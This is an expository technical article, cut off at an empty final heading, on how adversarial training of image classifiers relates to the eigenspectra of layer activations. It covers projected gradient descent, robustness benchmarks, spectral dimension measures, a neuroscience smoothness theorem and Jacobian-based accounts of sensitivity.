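# How adversarial training changes the eigenspectra of network representations

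## Adversarial training and the spectrum of a layer's activity

Adversarial training is a method of making image classifiers resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in their input. During training, an algorithm searches for the change to each image, within a fixed size limit, that most increases the network's loss, and the network learns from the changed image. Standard training uses only unchanged images. A matched pair is two networks with the same architecture, one given standard training and the other adversarial training. Their hidden layers can respond differently to the same photographs.

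A layer's eigenspectrum is one description of that response. It lists how much the activity varies, over a set of images, along each of a series of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction of greatest variance. Depending on the layer, most of the variance may lie along a handful of directions or be spread over hundreds. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) compared artificial networks with the visual cortex of macaques. They interpret a slowly falling spectrum as a sign that much of a layer's activity encodes fine features of the image. Adversarial perturbations are usually too fine for people to notice, so the spectrum is a reasonable place to look for a difference between fragile and robust networks.

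### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost identical to an ordinary one but that the network misclassifies. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the usual two conditions. A perturbation δ of an image x must change the predicted class to a wrong one, and its size in a stated norm must not exceed a limit ε, called the perturbation budget. Under the l-infinity norm, each pixel value may change by at most ε. Under the l2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes may be at most ε, so most of the change may be concentrated in a few pixels. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the most common budget is 8/255 in l-infinity, about 3% of the range of each colour value.

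Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The inner maximization finds the worst permitted perturbation of each image, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Setting ε to zero gives standard training. If the loss stays small for every permitted perturbation, no attack within the budget can succeed.

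Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Training therefore relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent, which works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel value a small step η in the direction that raises the loss.
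3. If the result lies outside the budget, project it back to the nearest permitted point.
4. Repeat a fixed number of times, then train the network on the final image with the original label.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where Π is the projection. The procedure climbs the loss; the word "descent" in its name refers to descent on the negative of the loss.

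To see how close this procedure comes to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, although, as they acknowledged, it does not rule out isolated points of much higher loss.

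Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced a widely used variant, TRADES, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the clean image, for the largest change that a permitted perturbation can make to the network's prediction. A coefficient sets the weight of the penalty, and so the balance between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack.

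### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. No one can search every point within the budget, so an attack may miss perturbations that would succeed. Salvatore and colleagues point out that measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the share of images for which no successful perturbation exists, and a stronger attack may lower it.

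RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores published defences with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. Its reference network with standard training classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0% under attack at 8/255. In the April 2026 leaderboard, the method of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.04% under attack and TRADES reaches 53.08%. The top network, a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024 trained with 300 million added synthetic images, reaches 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on clean images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists this network as first.

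Two papers report higher figures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names a network with an added operator called MeanSparse as the most robust, with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%. An attack adapted to the operator lowers this to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks the network second. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a large vision transformer. This is the paper's own AutoAttack measurement, and the April 2026 leaderboard does not include the model. The best CIFAR-10 networks therefore classify roughly three in four images correctly under attack.

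Most direct measurements of spectra date from 2019 to 2022. The strongest leaderboard entry from before 2022 scored 66.56%, and many of the networks in common use then scored well below that. A spectral difference found in moderately robust networks may therefore differ in size, or even in direction, in the best current ones.

### From a table of images to a spectrum

Suppose a researcher shows M images to a network and records the activity of D units in one layer. The result is a table X with M rows, one for each image, and D columns, one for each unit. After subtracting from every column its own mean, the researcher forms the activation covariance matrix

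$$C = \frac{1}{M} X^{\top} X$$

which has D rows and D columns. The entry in row i and column j is the covariance of units i and j: positive if the two tend to be active for the same images, negative if one tends to be active when the other is not, and near zero if they vary independently. The diagonal holds the variance of each unit.

The eigenvectors of C are the layer's principal components, the perpendicular directions mentioned above. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activity along its component. For example, if two units each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so one direction carries 95% of the variance even though both units are active. The eigenspectrum is the list of eigenvalues in descending order (λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ ≥ …).

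Some papers define the matrix without subtracting the mean. In *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, for instance, Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022) write it as an average of products of raw activity. In layers whose units never take negative values, the first eigenvalue of such a matrix can largely reflect the average response to all images rather than differences between them. An inflated first eigenvalue hardly affects a slope fitted further down the spectrum, but it can sharply lower a measure that gives the largest eigenvalues the most weight.

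Kong and colleagues used ordinary principal component analysis for networks, because a network gives the same response each time it receives the same image. Neural recordings contain noise, which adds variance unrelated to the images, so they used a cross-validated form of the analysis for their macaque data.

### Measures of the spectrum

Researchers usually reduce the spectrum to a single number. The decay exponent, alpha, comes from fitting a power law:

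$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and alpha is the negative of its slope. A larger alpha means that variance decays faster, so the hundredth component has half the variance of the fiftieth when alpha is 1 and a quarter when alpha is 2. Researchers are particularly interested in values near 1 because a theoretical result links smooth responses to values of alpha above a bound.

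The other common measures are counts of the directions in use. Two of them start from the share of the total variance that each component carries, $p_n = \lambda_n / \sum_i \lambda_i$. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_n p_n \ln p_n\Big)$$

The participation ratio uses squares instead:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_n \lambda_n\big)^2}{\sum_n \lambda_n^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_n p_n^2}$$

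If K eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio and the effective rank both equal K. If one eigenvalue dominates, both approach 1. In between, the participation ratio is never larger than the effective rank, because it squares the eigenvalues, which shrinks the contribution of small ones. A participation ratio of 30 in one paper and an effective rank of 150 in another may therefore describe the same layer. Papers can also measure different things. Salvatore and colleagues apply the participation ratio to sets of input images that a network assigns to one class, so their values are not dimensions of hidden activity.

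The 99% dimension is the smallest k that satisfies

$$\sum_{n=1}^{k}\lambda_n \;\ge\; 0.99\sum_{n}\lambda_n$$

or, in words, the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. Other thresholds are possible, and Kong and colleagues use 75% in one of their checks.

None of these measures depends on the overall size of the activity. Multiplying every response in the layer by ten multiplies every eigenvalue by a hundred, but leaves alpha, effective rank, participation ratio and 99% dimension unchanged.

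### How the measures can disagree

A larger alpha means a lower dimension when a spectrum follows a single power law from its first component to its last. With 1,000 eigenvalues, for example, the participation ratio is about 34 for the spectrum 1/n and about 2.5 for 1/n². Real spectra often bend, however, and then a larger alpha does not guarantee a lower dimension.

Compare 1/n with a spectrum that stays flat for its first 50 eigenvalues and afterwards falls as (50/n)², again with 1,000 eigenvalues in all:

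| Measure | 1/n | Flat for 50, then (50/n)² |
|---|---|---|
| Decay exponent | 1 | 2 (beyond component 50) |
| Participation ratio | 34 | 142 |
| Effective rank | 180 | 221 |
| 99% dimension | 928 | 721 |

The second spectrum has a steeper decay exponent, yet its participation ratio is four times as high because its leading components share the variance more evenly. In the 1/n spectrum, the first component holds 13% of the variance and the first ten hold 39%. In the bent spectrum, the first ten hold only about 10%, since the first fifty components have equal variance. The participation ratio depends mostly on these leading components, which have no effect on the tail exponent.

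The 99% dimension ranks the two spectra in the same order as the exponent does, because reaching 99% of the variance requires counting components far into the tail. The order reverses at a threshold of 50%, where the spectrum 1/n needs 24 components and the bent spectrum needs 49. So two counts of this kind can rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders if their thresholds differ.

Faster decay and lower dimension are therefore separate claims, and each needs its own measurement. The literature does not always distinguish them. For example, Kong and colleagues describe representations as lower-dimensional because their spectra decay faster. The representations in their networks may well be lower-dimensional, but a fitted exponent cannot establish this without the leading eigenvalues.

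### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Even with an agreed measure, its value for a given network depends on choices made before any eigenvalue is computed. Comparing a matched pair of networks is informative only if those choices are the same for both, and comparing results between papers requires knowing the choices used in each.

The most obvious factor in these results is the choice of layer. Early layers respond to edges and textures at particular places in the image, while late layers respond to combinations that help tell classes apart, so adversarial training may not change both in the same way. Some studies report every layer, and others select one by an outside criterion. Kong and colleagues, for example, compared 40 networks using the layer from each that best predicted the activity of macaque neurons. The relation they found between exponent and robustness depended on the regression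 method used to pick the layer.

The image set limits what the spectrum can show, since a layer's activity cannot vary along directions that the images never excite. Photographs from ImageNet, small CIFAR-10 images and adversarially perturbed copies of either will give different spectra for the same network, as will images at different resolutions. Kong and colleagues tested 1,250 grey-scale natural scenes at sizes from 40 to 80 pixels a side and found that alpha fell as resolution rose, in both robust and standard networks. Higher-resolution images contain more fine detail for the units to encode, and the tail of the spectrum rises.

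The number of images imposes a harder limit. After the mean is subtracted, M images yield at most M − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, however many units the layer has. The first stage of a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, has 802,816 units for an image of standard size. Kong and colleagues measured their networks with sets of 2,816 ImageNet images, so at most 2,815 components could have any variance. They repeated the measurement on three random sets, and the exponents barely changed. This rules out the random choice of images as an explanation of their results, but all three sets were the same size, so a bias due to size would affect them equally.

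The exponent also depends on the range of components included in the fit. Researchers often leave out the first few, which tend to depart from a straight line, and the last few, which are poorly estimated from the sample of images. In the bent spectrum above, a line fitted to components 1 to 50 gives an exponent of 0, while one fitted to components 10 to 999 gives about 1.8. Kong and colleagues used the range from 10 to 999 and checked that the range from 1 to 1,000 preserved the order of robust and standard networks. This check is weaker than it seems, because half of the points in a fit from 1 to 1,000 lie beyond component 500 and the leading components have little influence on either line. Some layers are also too small for such a range. The penultimate layer of a ResNet-18, the last hidden layer before the classifier, has only 512 units.

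Researchers must also decide how to divide a convolutional layer's activity into units and samples. The activity forms a set of maps, one per filter, with a value for each position in the image. Treating every value as a separate unit keeps all spatial detail but produces enormous tables. Averaging each map over its positions leaves one unit per filter but discards variation that cancels out across the image. Counting every position as an additional sample makes the spectrum describe small patches of the image instead of whole images. Drawing a random subset of units keeps the table small but limits the number of components to the size of the subset. Kong and colleagues did this in their resolution test, using 166 units to match the 166 neurons in their recordings. Because these procedures measure different things, an exponent from averaged maps is not comparable with one from complete maps.

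### Direction and relevance

Once the spectrum has been measured properly, we still need to know which way adversarial training moves it and whether that movement contributes to robustness or only accompanies it.

Adversarial training could plausibly make a layer's spectrum fall faster or more slowly. A network that learns to ignore fine detail might lose the many weak components that encoded it, and its spectrum would then fall faster. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, and concluded that a robust decision boundary can be much more complicated than an ordinary one. A layer that supports a more complicated boundary might well use more directions, which would make its spectrum fall more slowly. Both effects could occur at once, in different layers or in different parts of one spectrum, as in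 the example with the flat head and steep tail.

The eigenspectrum describes how a layer's activity differs from one image to another, while robustness depends on how far the activity moves when a single image changes slightly. This sensitivity is described by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the activity with respect to the input. Two layers with identical spectra can have very different Jacobians, so the spectrum alone does not determine how sensitive a layer is.

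Matched pairs also differ in more than robustness. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with published figures for standard networks of the same or a closely related architecture, and found it 7.6 percentage points lower on average at the 8/255 budget. A difference between the spectra of such a pair might therefore reflect the loss of clean accuracy as much as the gain in robustness. The most robust networks were also trained on millions of synthetic images that ordinary standard networks never received. Correlations between spectrum and robustness cannot separate the effects of robustness, clean accuracy and training data. Spectral regularization comes closer to separating them by adding a penalty to standard training that pushes the spectrum of the activations towards a chosen shape. Attacking the resulting network then tests whether the new shape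 made it more robust.

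## Theory: what smoothness requires of the spectrum

A theorem from neuroscience connects a layer's eigenspectrum to its Jacobian, although two layers with the same eigenspectrum can have very different Jacobians. If a population of neurons responds smoothly to its input, its eigenvalues must fall off faster than a certain rate. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) proved this in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* to account for recordings from mice. Their theorem led others to ask whether fragile image classifiers have spectra that fall too slowly.

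In this theory, a population carries the most information when its responses are uncorrelated and fill many dimensions, which gives a flat spectrum, but it withstands disturbance best when they are correlated and fill fewer dimensions, which gives a steep one. The theorem establishes how flat the spectrum can be before the code stops being smooth.

### The bound

Suppose that the stimuli form a set of d dimensions, so that d numbers are enough to pick out one stimulus from the set. Let f(s) be the response of N neurons to stimulus s, and let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, restate the theorem as follows. As N tends to infinity, f can be continuous and differentiable only if λₙ decays faster than

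$$n^{-(1+2/d)}$$

The critical exponent, 1 + 2/d, is 3 for stimuli with one dimension, 1.5 for four and 1.25 for eight. It approaches 1 for large d, so the spectrum of a smooth code for high-dimensional stimuli can be no flatter than about 1/n. Among codes that fail this condition, Barrios Morales (2024), in *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks*, distinguishes those with an exponent between 1 and 1 + 2/d, which can be continuous but not differentiable, from those with an exponent below 1, which cannot be continuous.

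### Why slow decay makes a code rough

The one-dimensional case shows where the bound comes from. Let the stimulus be an angle x, such as the direction of a drifting grating, with all angles equally common. A population can encode x through pairs of responses, $a_k\cos kx$ and $a_k\sin kx$, one pair for each whole number k. Pairs with larger k change faster with x and carry finer information about it. Each pair contributes two eigenvalues of $a_k^2/2$ to the spectrum.

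When x changes slightly, pair k moves at the rate $k\,a_k$. The squared slope of the whole code is therefore

$$|f'(x)|^2 = \sum_k k^2 a_k^2$$

If the variance of the pairs falls as $a_k^2 = k^{-\alpha}$, this sum becomes $\sum_k k^{2-\alpha}$, which is finite only when alpha is above 3. That is the theorem's value for d = 1. The squared slope depends on the number of pairs as follows:

| Alpha | 10 pairs | 1,000 pairs | Infinitely many pairs |
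|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,000 | infinite |
| 3 | 2.9 | 7.5 | infinite |
| 4 | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

With an alpha of 2 and infinitely many pairs, the total variance is still finite, so the responses stay bounded. But turning the stimulus by 0.01 radians moves the response by 0.18, an amplification of about 18, and turning it by 0.0001 radians moves the response by 0.018, an amplification of about 177. When the spectrum decays this slowly, the amplification grows without limit as the change in the stimulus shrinks.

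A stimulus space with more dimensions has more low-frequency patterns. In $d$ dimensions, the number of independent patterns with frequency up to $k$ grows roughly as $k^d$, so the $n$-th component needs a frequency of at least about $n^{1/d}$. That component adds about $n^{2/d}\,n^{-\alpha}$ to the squared slope. The sum over all $n$ is finite only if $\alpha > 1 + 2/d$.

In this argument, the lowest frequencies have the largest variances, which is the smoothest arrangement a given spectrum allows. If the spectrum falls too slowly for even this arrangement to be smooth, no arrangement is smooth. If it falls quickly enough, the code can still be rough if it puts its large variances on high frequencies. A fast enough fall is therefore necessary for smoothness but not sufficient.

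### Measurements in mouse visual cortex

Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of awake mice viewing 2,800 ImageNet photographs, each shown twice. They used cross-validated principal component analysis (cvPCA) to separate the response to the image from noise. This method finds the components in one set of repeats, then measures how well the activity along each component agrees between the two sets. Noise differs from one repeat to the next, so on average it should not contribute to the agreement.

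The variance of the n-th component of the neural responses fell roughly as 1/n. This pattern remained when Stringer and colleagues whitened the images, which removes the correlations between pixels. This suggests that the pattern did not simply come from the power-law spectrum of natural images.

They then showed the mice stimuli that varied in fewer dimensions. Schaeffer, Casademunt and Mudur (2019), in *Towards Unifying Smooth Neural Codes with Adversarially Robust Representations*, quote the exponents from these recordings, which appear here beside the theoretical minimum:

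| Stimuli | Minimum, 1 + 2/d | Measured alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | just above 1 | 1.04 |
| Whitened natural images | just above 1 | 1.06 |
| Eight-dimensional | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| Four-dimensional | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| One-dimensional | 3 | 3.51 |

The spectrum became steeper as the stimuli became simpler, and every exponent stayed above its minimum of 1 + 2/d. This is better evidence for the theory than the value near 1 alone, because few of the many mechanisms that could produce a single exponent would also make it follow 1 + 2/d. Still, the exponents for simple stimuli exceed the minimum by between 0.15 and 0.51, so they fit the claim that the cortical code is smooth better than the claim that its spectrum decays as slowly as smoothness permits. The natural-image result also depends on d, which nobody knows for photographs. An exponent of 1.04 meets the condition only if the images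 vary in more than 50 dimensions. Nassar and colleagues faced the same problem with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and assumed that its dimension was high enough to treat the bound as 1.

Kong and colleagues applied cvPCA to recordings from macaques and again found an exponent close to 1, but cautioned that 166 neurons are too few to establish its value. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* also reports spectra without a characteristic scale in people.

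Pospisil and Pillow (2024) re-analyzed the mouse data in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* and showed that cvPCA gives biased estimates. Noise shifts the components it finds away from the true directions of greatest stimulus-driven variance. *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* describes the same flaw. In simulations that matched the mouse recordings and had a known exponent, cvPCA consistently underestimated the exponent, while Pospisil and Pillow's own method recovered it. Their method estimates the averages of successive powers of the eigenvalues, which can be done without bias from noisy data, and then finds the spectrum that best reproduces them.

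Applied to seven recordings of responses to natural images, this method gave a broken power law, with an exponent of about 0.5 over the first ten components and about 1.2 after that. cvPCA gave an average exponent of 1.01. The measures of dimension disagreed, as they can when a spectrum bends. The participation ratio was 1.68 times that of a pure 1/n spectrum, but it took only 357 components, instead of 902, to explain 75% of the variance. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), keeps the broken power law and describes the representation as substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work suggested.

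A tail exponent of 1.2 still satisfies the smoothness condition if the images vary in more than ten dimensions. However, it is not at the limit, and Pospisil and Pillow conclude that this weakens the theory as an explanation of the spectrum. They suggest an alternative, in which an efficient code averages over noisy input and this alone makes the spectrum fall steeply. Mouse cortex might then have a steep tail even if smoothness had no effect on it.

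### The prediction for networks

Image classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial examples resembles the roughness that the theorem describes. Kong and colleagues reasoned that networks with an exponent (alpha here) below 1 should be vulnerable to small perturbations, and that robust networks should have higher exponents, closer to 1. Adversarial training should therefore increase alpha. Kong and colleagues did find slightly larger exponents in robust networks, but these were still well below 1.

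They read a slowly falling spectrum as a sign of fine detail because, in the mouse data, the later components carried variance related to finer features of the image. This reading supports the same prediction.

Researchers still infer fragility from slow spectral decay. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) compares a geometry-aware training method with ordinary end-to-end training. Both produced broken power-law spectra, but the eigenvalues of the end-to-end networks fell more slowly in the tail, which the paper gives as the reason they were less robust. The networks also differed in how they were trained, so the comparison cannot show that the slower decay caused the fragility, and that claim rests on the theory.

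A code is rough when its eigenspectrum decays slowly, which means the exponent alpha is small. Schaeffer and colleagues write the reverse in their introduction, that exponents above the critical value make a code fractal, meaning rough at every scale. Their own example of a one-dimensional stimulus contradicts this, since an exponent of 2 gives a rough code and an exponent of 4 gives a smooth one.

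### One spectrum, any sensitivity

The theorem runs from smoothness to fast decay. The prediction for networks needs the reverse: that a faster-decaying spectrum makes a layer less sensitive. A code with only two units is enough to show that this does not follow. Let x be an angle, with all angles equally common, and let the response be

$$f(x) = (\cos kx,\ \sin kx)$$

for some whole number k ≥ 1. Both units have mean 0 and variance 1/2, and their covariance is 0. The covariance matrix is therefore half the identity, whatever the value of k:

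$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 1/2, so the effective rank, participation ratio and 99% dimension are all 2. But the derivative of f has length k, because the response goes round its circle k times each time x goes round its own circle once.

With k = 1, a change of 0.01 radians in x moves the response by 0.01. With k = 100, the same change moves it by 0.96, and a change of about 0.03 radians moves it to the opposite side of the circle. Suppose a classifier assigns x to one of two classes by the sign of the first unit's response. Some stimuli lie π/2 radians from the nearest class boundary when k = 1, but none lies more than 0.016 radians away when k = 100. A perturbation of that size can therefore change the class assigned to any stimulus in the second code, even though the two codes have the same spectrum.

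The same construction works for steep spectra. Replacing any code f(x) for an angle with f(kx) multiplies its slope by k and leaves its spectrum unchanged. The spectrum stays the same because kx is also spread evenly round the circle, so the new code produces each response as often as the old one did. Even a code with an alpha of 4, which easily satisfies the theorem, can therefore be made arbitrarily sensitive.

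A flatter spectrum can also accompany lower sensitivity. If a total variance of 1 is spread equally over the ten pairs with frequencies 1 to 10, the spectrum is flat and the slope is about 6.2. If the variances instead fall as $k^{-4}$, with the same total, and all the frequencies are multiplied by 100, the slope is about 120. A network with the second, steeper spectrum would be about twenty times as sensitive as a network with the first.

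Researchers compute the eigenspectrum from a table of activity in which each row is the response to one image. Shuffling the rows, so that each image is paired with another image's response, leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. The eigenspectrum therefore contains no information about which image produced which response, and sensitivity depends on that pairing.

### Finite networks meet the bound automatically

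The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many neurons and distinguishes finite slopes from infinite ones. For an ordinary image classifier, we know without measuring that the slope is finite. Most such networks compute weighted sums, then keep the positive values and replace the negative ones with zero. This makes them piecewise linear, meaning that the space of images divides into a finite number of regions, and within each region a layer's activity is a linear function of the pixels with a fixed slope. Because there are finitely many regions, one of these slopes is the largest, and the layer cannot amplify any perturbation by more than that.

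In their conclusion, Schaeffer and colleagues expect every convolutional network to satisfy the bound trivially, and infer that robustness must require some further criterion. The networks they measured had exponents on the smooth side of the bound, although attacks are known to fool networks of this kind.

A layer of 1,000 units has at most 1,000 non-zero eigenvalues. The spectrum is zero after that, so it ultimately decays faster than any power law. An exponent of 0.7 fitted between components 10 and 999 describes only that range, so it does not contradict the theorem.

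Satisfying the bound also offers little protection, because a finite slope can be enormous. A piecewise-linear network can amplify a perturbation by at most the product of the largest singular values of its layers' weight matrices. If the largest singular value is 2 in each of 20 layers, this product is about a million. A network that amplified some perturbations a million times would count as smooth under the theorem but be useless against an attack.

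Nassar and colleagues point to evidence that sufficiently wide networks show the effects that theory derives for infinite width. The one-dimensional table above partly supports this, since with an alpha of 2 the squared slope grows in proportion to the number of pairs. A slowly decaying spectrum sets a minimum sensitivity for a finite layer, and for simple stimuli that minimum can be high.

For stimuli as varied as images, the smallest possible slope may hardly depend on alpha. Consider a stimulus made of 100 independent angles, for which the critical exponent is 1.02. The slowest patterns are the sine and cosine of each angle, which give 200 patterns of frequency 1. The sines and cosines of the sum and difference of each pair of angles give another 19,800 patterns, of frequency √2. A code with 1,000 components can therefore be built without any frequency above √2. Its squared slope, added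 up over the 100 angles, can be as low as 1.8 times its total variance if its spectrum is flat, and 1.2 times if its spectrum is 1/n. Taking square roots, moving from an exponent of 0 to an exponent of 1 lowers the smallest possible slope by less than a fifth. The infinite slopes in the theorem come from components much further out in the spectrum, because more than 10³⁰ patterns have frequencies below 10.

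The calculation shows that a fitted exponent may imply little about sensitivity when d is large, although photographs are not sets of independent angles and their dimension may be well below 100. If robust and standard networks differ substantially in sensitivity, the difference must come mainly from which image features carry the variance.

### What an exponent below 1 can still indicate

A fitted alpha below 1 shows that weak components hold a large share of the variance, assuming that the power law describes the whole spectrum. With 1,000 components, those beyond the hundredth hold 17% of the variance when alpha is 1.2, 31% when it is 1 and 56% when it is 0.7. Whether this makes a layer fragile depends on what those components encode. If they respond to fine texture, as Kong and colleagues suspected, altering the pixels slightly may change the activity a lot, but it need not if they encode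 many different coarse features. Researchers can test this by measuring which spatial frequencies the units prefer, or by perturbing the images and recording how much the activity changes.

An exponent below 1 also differs from those measured in the visual cortex. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) found exponents just above 1 in the early layers of a deep network, below 1 in the intermediate layers and at least 1 in the final layers. It contrasted the slow decay in the intermediate layers with the spectra of mice and macaques. Since the exponent fell and then rose with depth, a comparison between a robust and a standard network needs to cover several layers to test the prediction.

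The range of the fit also matters, because the theorem concerns the tail of the spectrum. Stringer and colleagues fitted components 11 to 500. *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2020) fitted only the first ten, because the spectra of its networks dropped sharply at about the tenth component and the first ten explained more than 95% of the variance. That exponent describes how evenly the dominant components share the variance, so the bound of 1 + 2/d does not apply to it. In the re-analysed mouse data, the choice of range alone determines whether a recording's exponent is above or below 1.

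The theorem would apply more directly to exponents measured across a series of increasingly wide networks. If the exponent stayed below 1 as the layers widened, and the power law extended to each new component, the layers' sensitivity would eventually have to grow. A single network of fixed width cannot show this trend. For a matched pair, the prediction that adversarial training raises alpha is therefore a hypothesis about how networks distribute variance between coarse and fine features. Whether it is true depends on how training changes the features themselves.

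## How adversarial training reduces sensitivity to the input

The loss in adversarial training is high whenever a small change to an image moves the network's output towards a wrong class. Training therefore acts directly on sensitivity, and affects the eigenspectrum only through the feature changes that reduce sensitivity. There is good evidence that sensitivity falls, and a theorem explains why for a simplified form of adversarial training. The effect of adversarial training on the eigenspectrum is much harder to predict.

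### The Jacobian and its singular values

Let f(x) be the activity of a layer for an image x. Its matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian J(x), has one row for each unit and one column for each pixel value. For a small perturbation δ,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta$$

In a piecewise-linear network, this linear approximation is exact as long as x + δ lies in the same linear region as x. Within a region, the Jacobian is the product of the layers' weight matrices, with the rows of units that are inactive for x set to zero. Two images that activate different units therefore have different Jacobians, although the weights are the same.

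A singular value decomposition splits the Jacobian into separate channels. It gives perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in the space of images and a gain σᵢ for each. A perturbation of length 1 along vᵢ moves the activity by a distance σᵢ, and perturbations along different vᵢ move it in perpendicular directions. These gains are the singular values, listed from the largest down. For any small perturbation, the squared movement is

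$$\|J\delta\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i\cdot\delta)^2$$

A perturbation of length ε can thus move the activity by at most σ₁ε, and it reaches that maximum only if it points along v₁. Random perturbations move the activity far less. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If one singular value is 10 and the rest are zero, a perturbation of length 1 along v₁ moves the activity by 10, while a random one of the same length typically moves it by about 0.18. This is why a network can tolerate random noise and still fail under attack.

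The singular values form a spectrum of their own, separate from the eigenspectrum of the activity.

### Iterated attacks and the power method

The power method is a standard way to find a matrix's largest singular value. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by J and then by the transpose of J, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along vᵢ by σᵢ² before rescaling, so the component with the largest gain grows relative to the others. If the gains are 2 and 1 and the two components start equal, the weaker one is a quarter of the stronger after one round and about a millionth of it after ten.

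Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2020), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, showed that projected gradient descent does nearly the same thing. Suppose that the attack looks for the perturbation, within an l2 budget, that moves the network's output furthest from its output for the clean image. Each step then has three parts:

1. A forward pass computes how far the current perturbation has moved the output, which is Jδ.
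2. A backward pass computes the gradient of that distance with respect to the pixels, which is the transpose of J times the direction of Jδ.
3. The attack adds a multiple of this gradient to the perturbation and projects the result back into the budget.

If the multiple of the gradient added to the old perturbation is very large, the old perturbation no longer matters, and the new one is the gradient rescaled to length ε. This update is one round of the power method, so repeating it makes the attack converge on v₁, the direction in which the network is most sensitive. Training on the resulting examples reduces the gain in that direction.

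The analogy may also explain why training on single-step attacks often fails to protect against iterated ones. A single step corresponds to one round of the power method, which Roth and colleagues note does not generally get close enough to the leading singular vector.

For budgets in other norms, the quantity that replaces the largest singular value is the operator norm:

$$\|J\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1}\|Jv\|_q$$

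Here p is the norm that limits the perturbation and q is the norm that measures the output's movement. When both are l2, the operator norm is the largest singular value. When the perturbation is limited in l-infinity, as is common, and movement is measured in l2, computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard, so the attack only approximates it. The largest singular value still gives an upper bound, because a perturbation that changes each of n pixel values by at most ε has an l2 length of at most ε√n.

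### When the equivalence holds

Under certain conditions the correspondence is exact, and adversarial training becomes ordinary training with a penalty on the Jacobian. If the Jacobian is constant throughout the budget, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q = \epsilon\,\|J(x)\|_{p,q}$$

Penalizing the largest movement of the output is then the same as penalizing the operator norm. Roth and colleagues also prove that the attack and the power method produce the same perturbation at every step. Their theorem holds for the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms when every perturbation within the budget keeps the image in the same linear region, the step size tends to infinity, and the attack maximizes the distance between the clean and perturbed logits, the scores that the network converts into class probabilities.

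The last requirement excludes the method of Mądry and colleagues as it is usually used, with an attack that maximizes the classification loss. This attack pushes the logits roughly away from the correct class and towards the highest-scoring incorrect classes, but the logits may move further in another direction. TRADES is closer to the theorem's objective, but it measures movement in the predicted probabilities, so it does not match exactly either.

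The linear-region requirement is also strict, because a perturbation of ordinary size usually switches some units on or off. Roth and colleagues argue that the correspondence remains a good approximation wherever the Jacobian stays roughly constant. They tested this by comparing the actual change in penultimate-layer activity with the change the Jacobian predicts. In adversarially trained networks, the prediction was accurate for perturbations up to about the size of the perturbation budget used in training, even when the perturbations were adversarial. It was much less accurate in standard networks. The approximation is therefore best in networks that are already robust, which supports describing the outcome of adversarial training as a smaller operator norm but gives less support for describing its early stages that way.

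### Singular values after training

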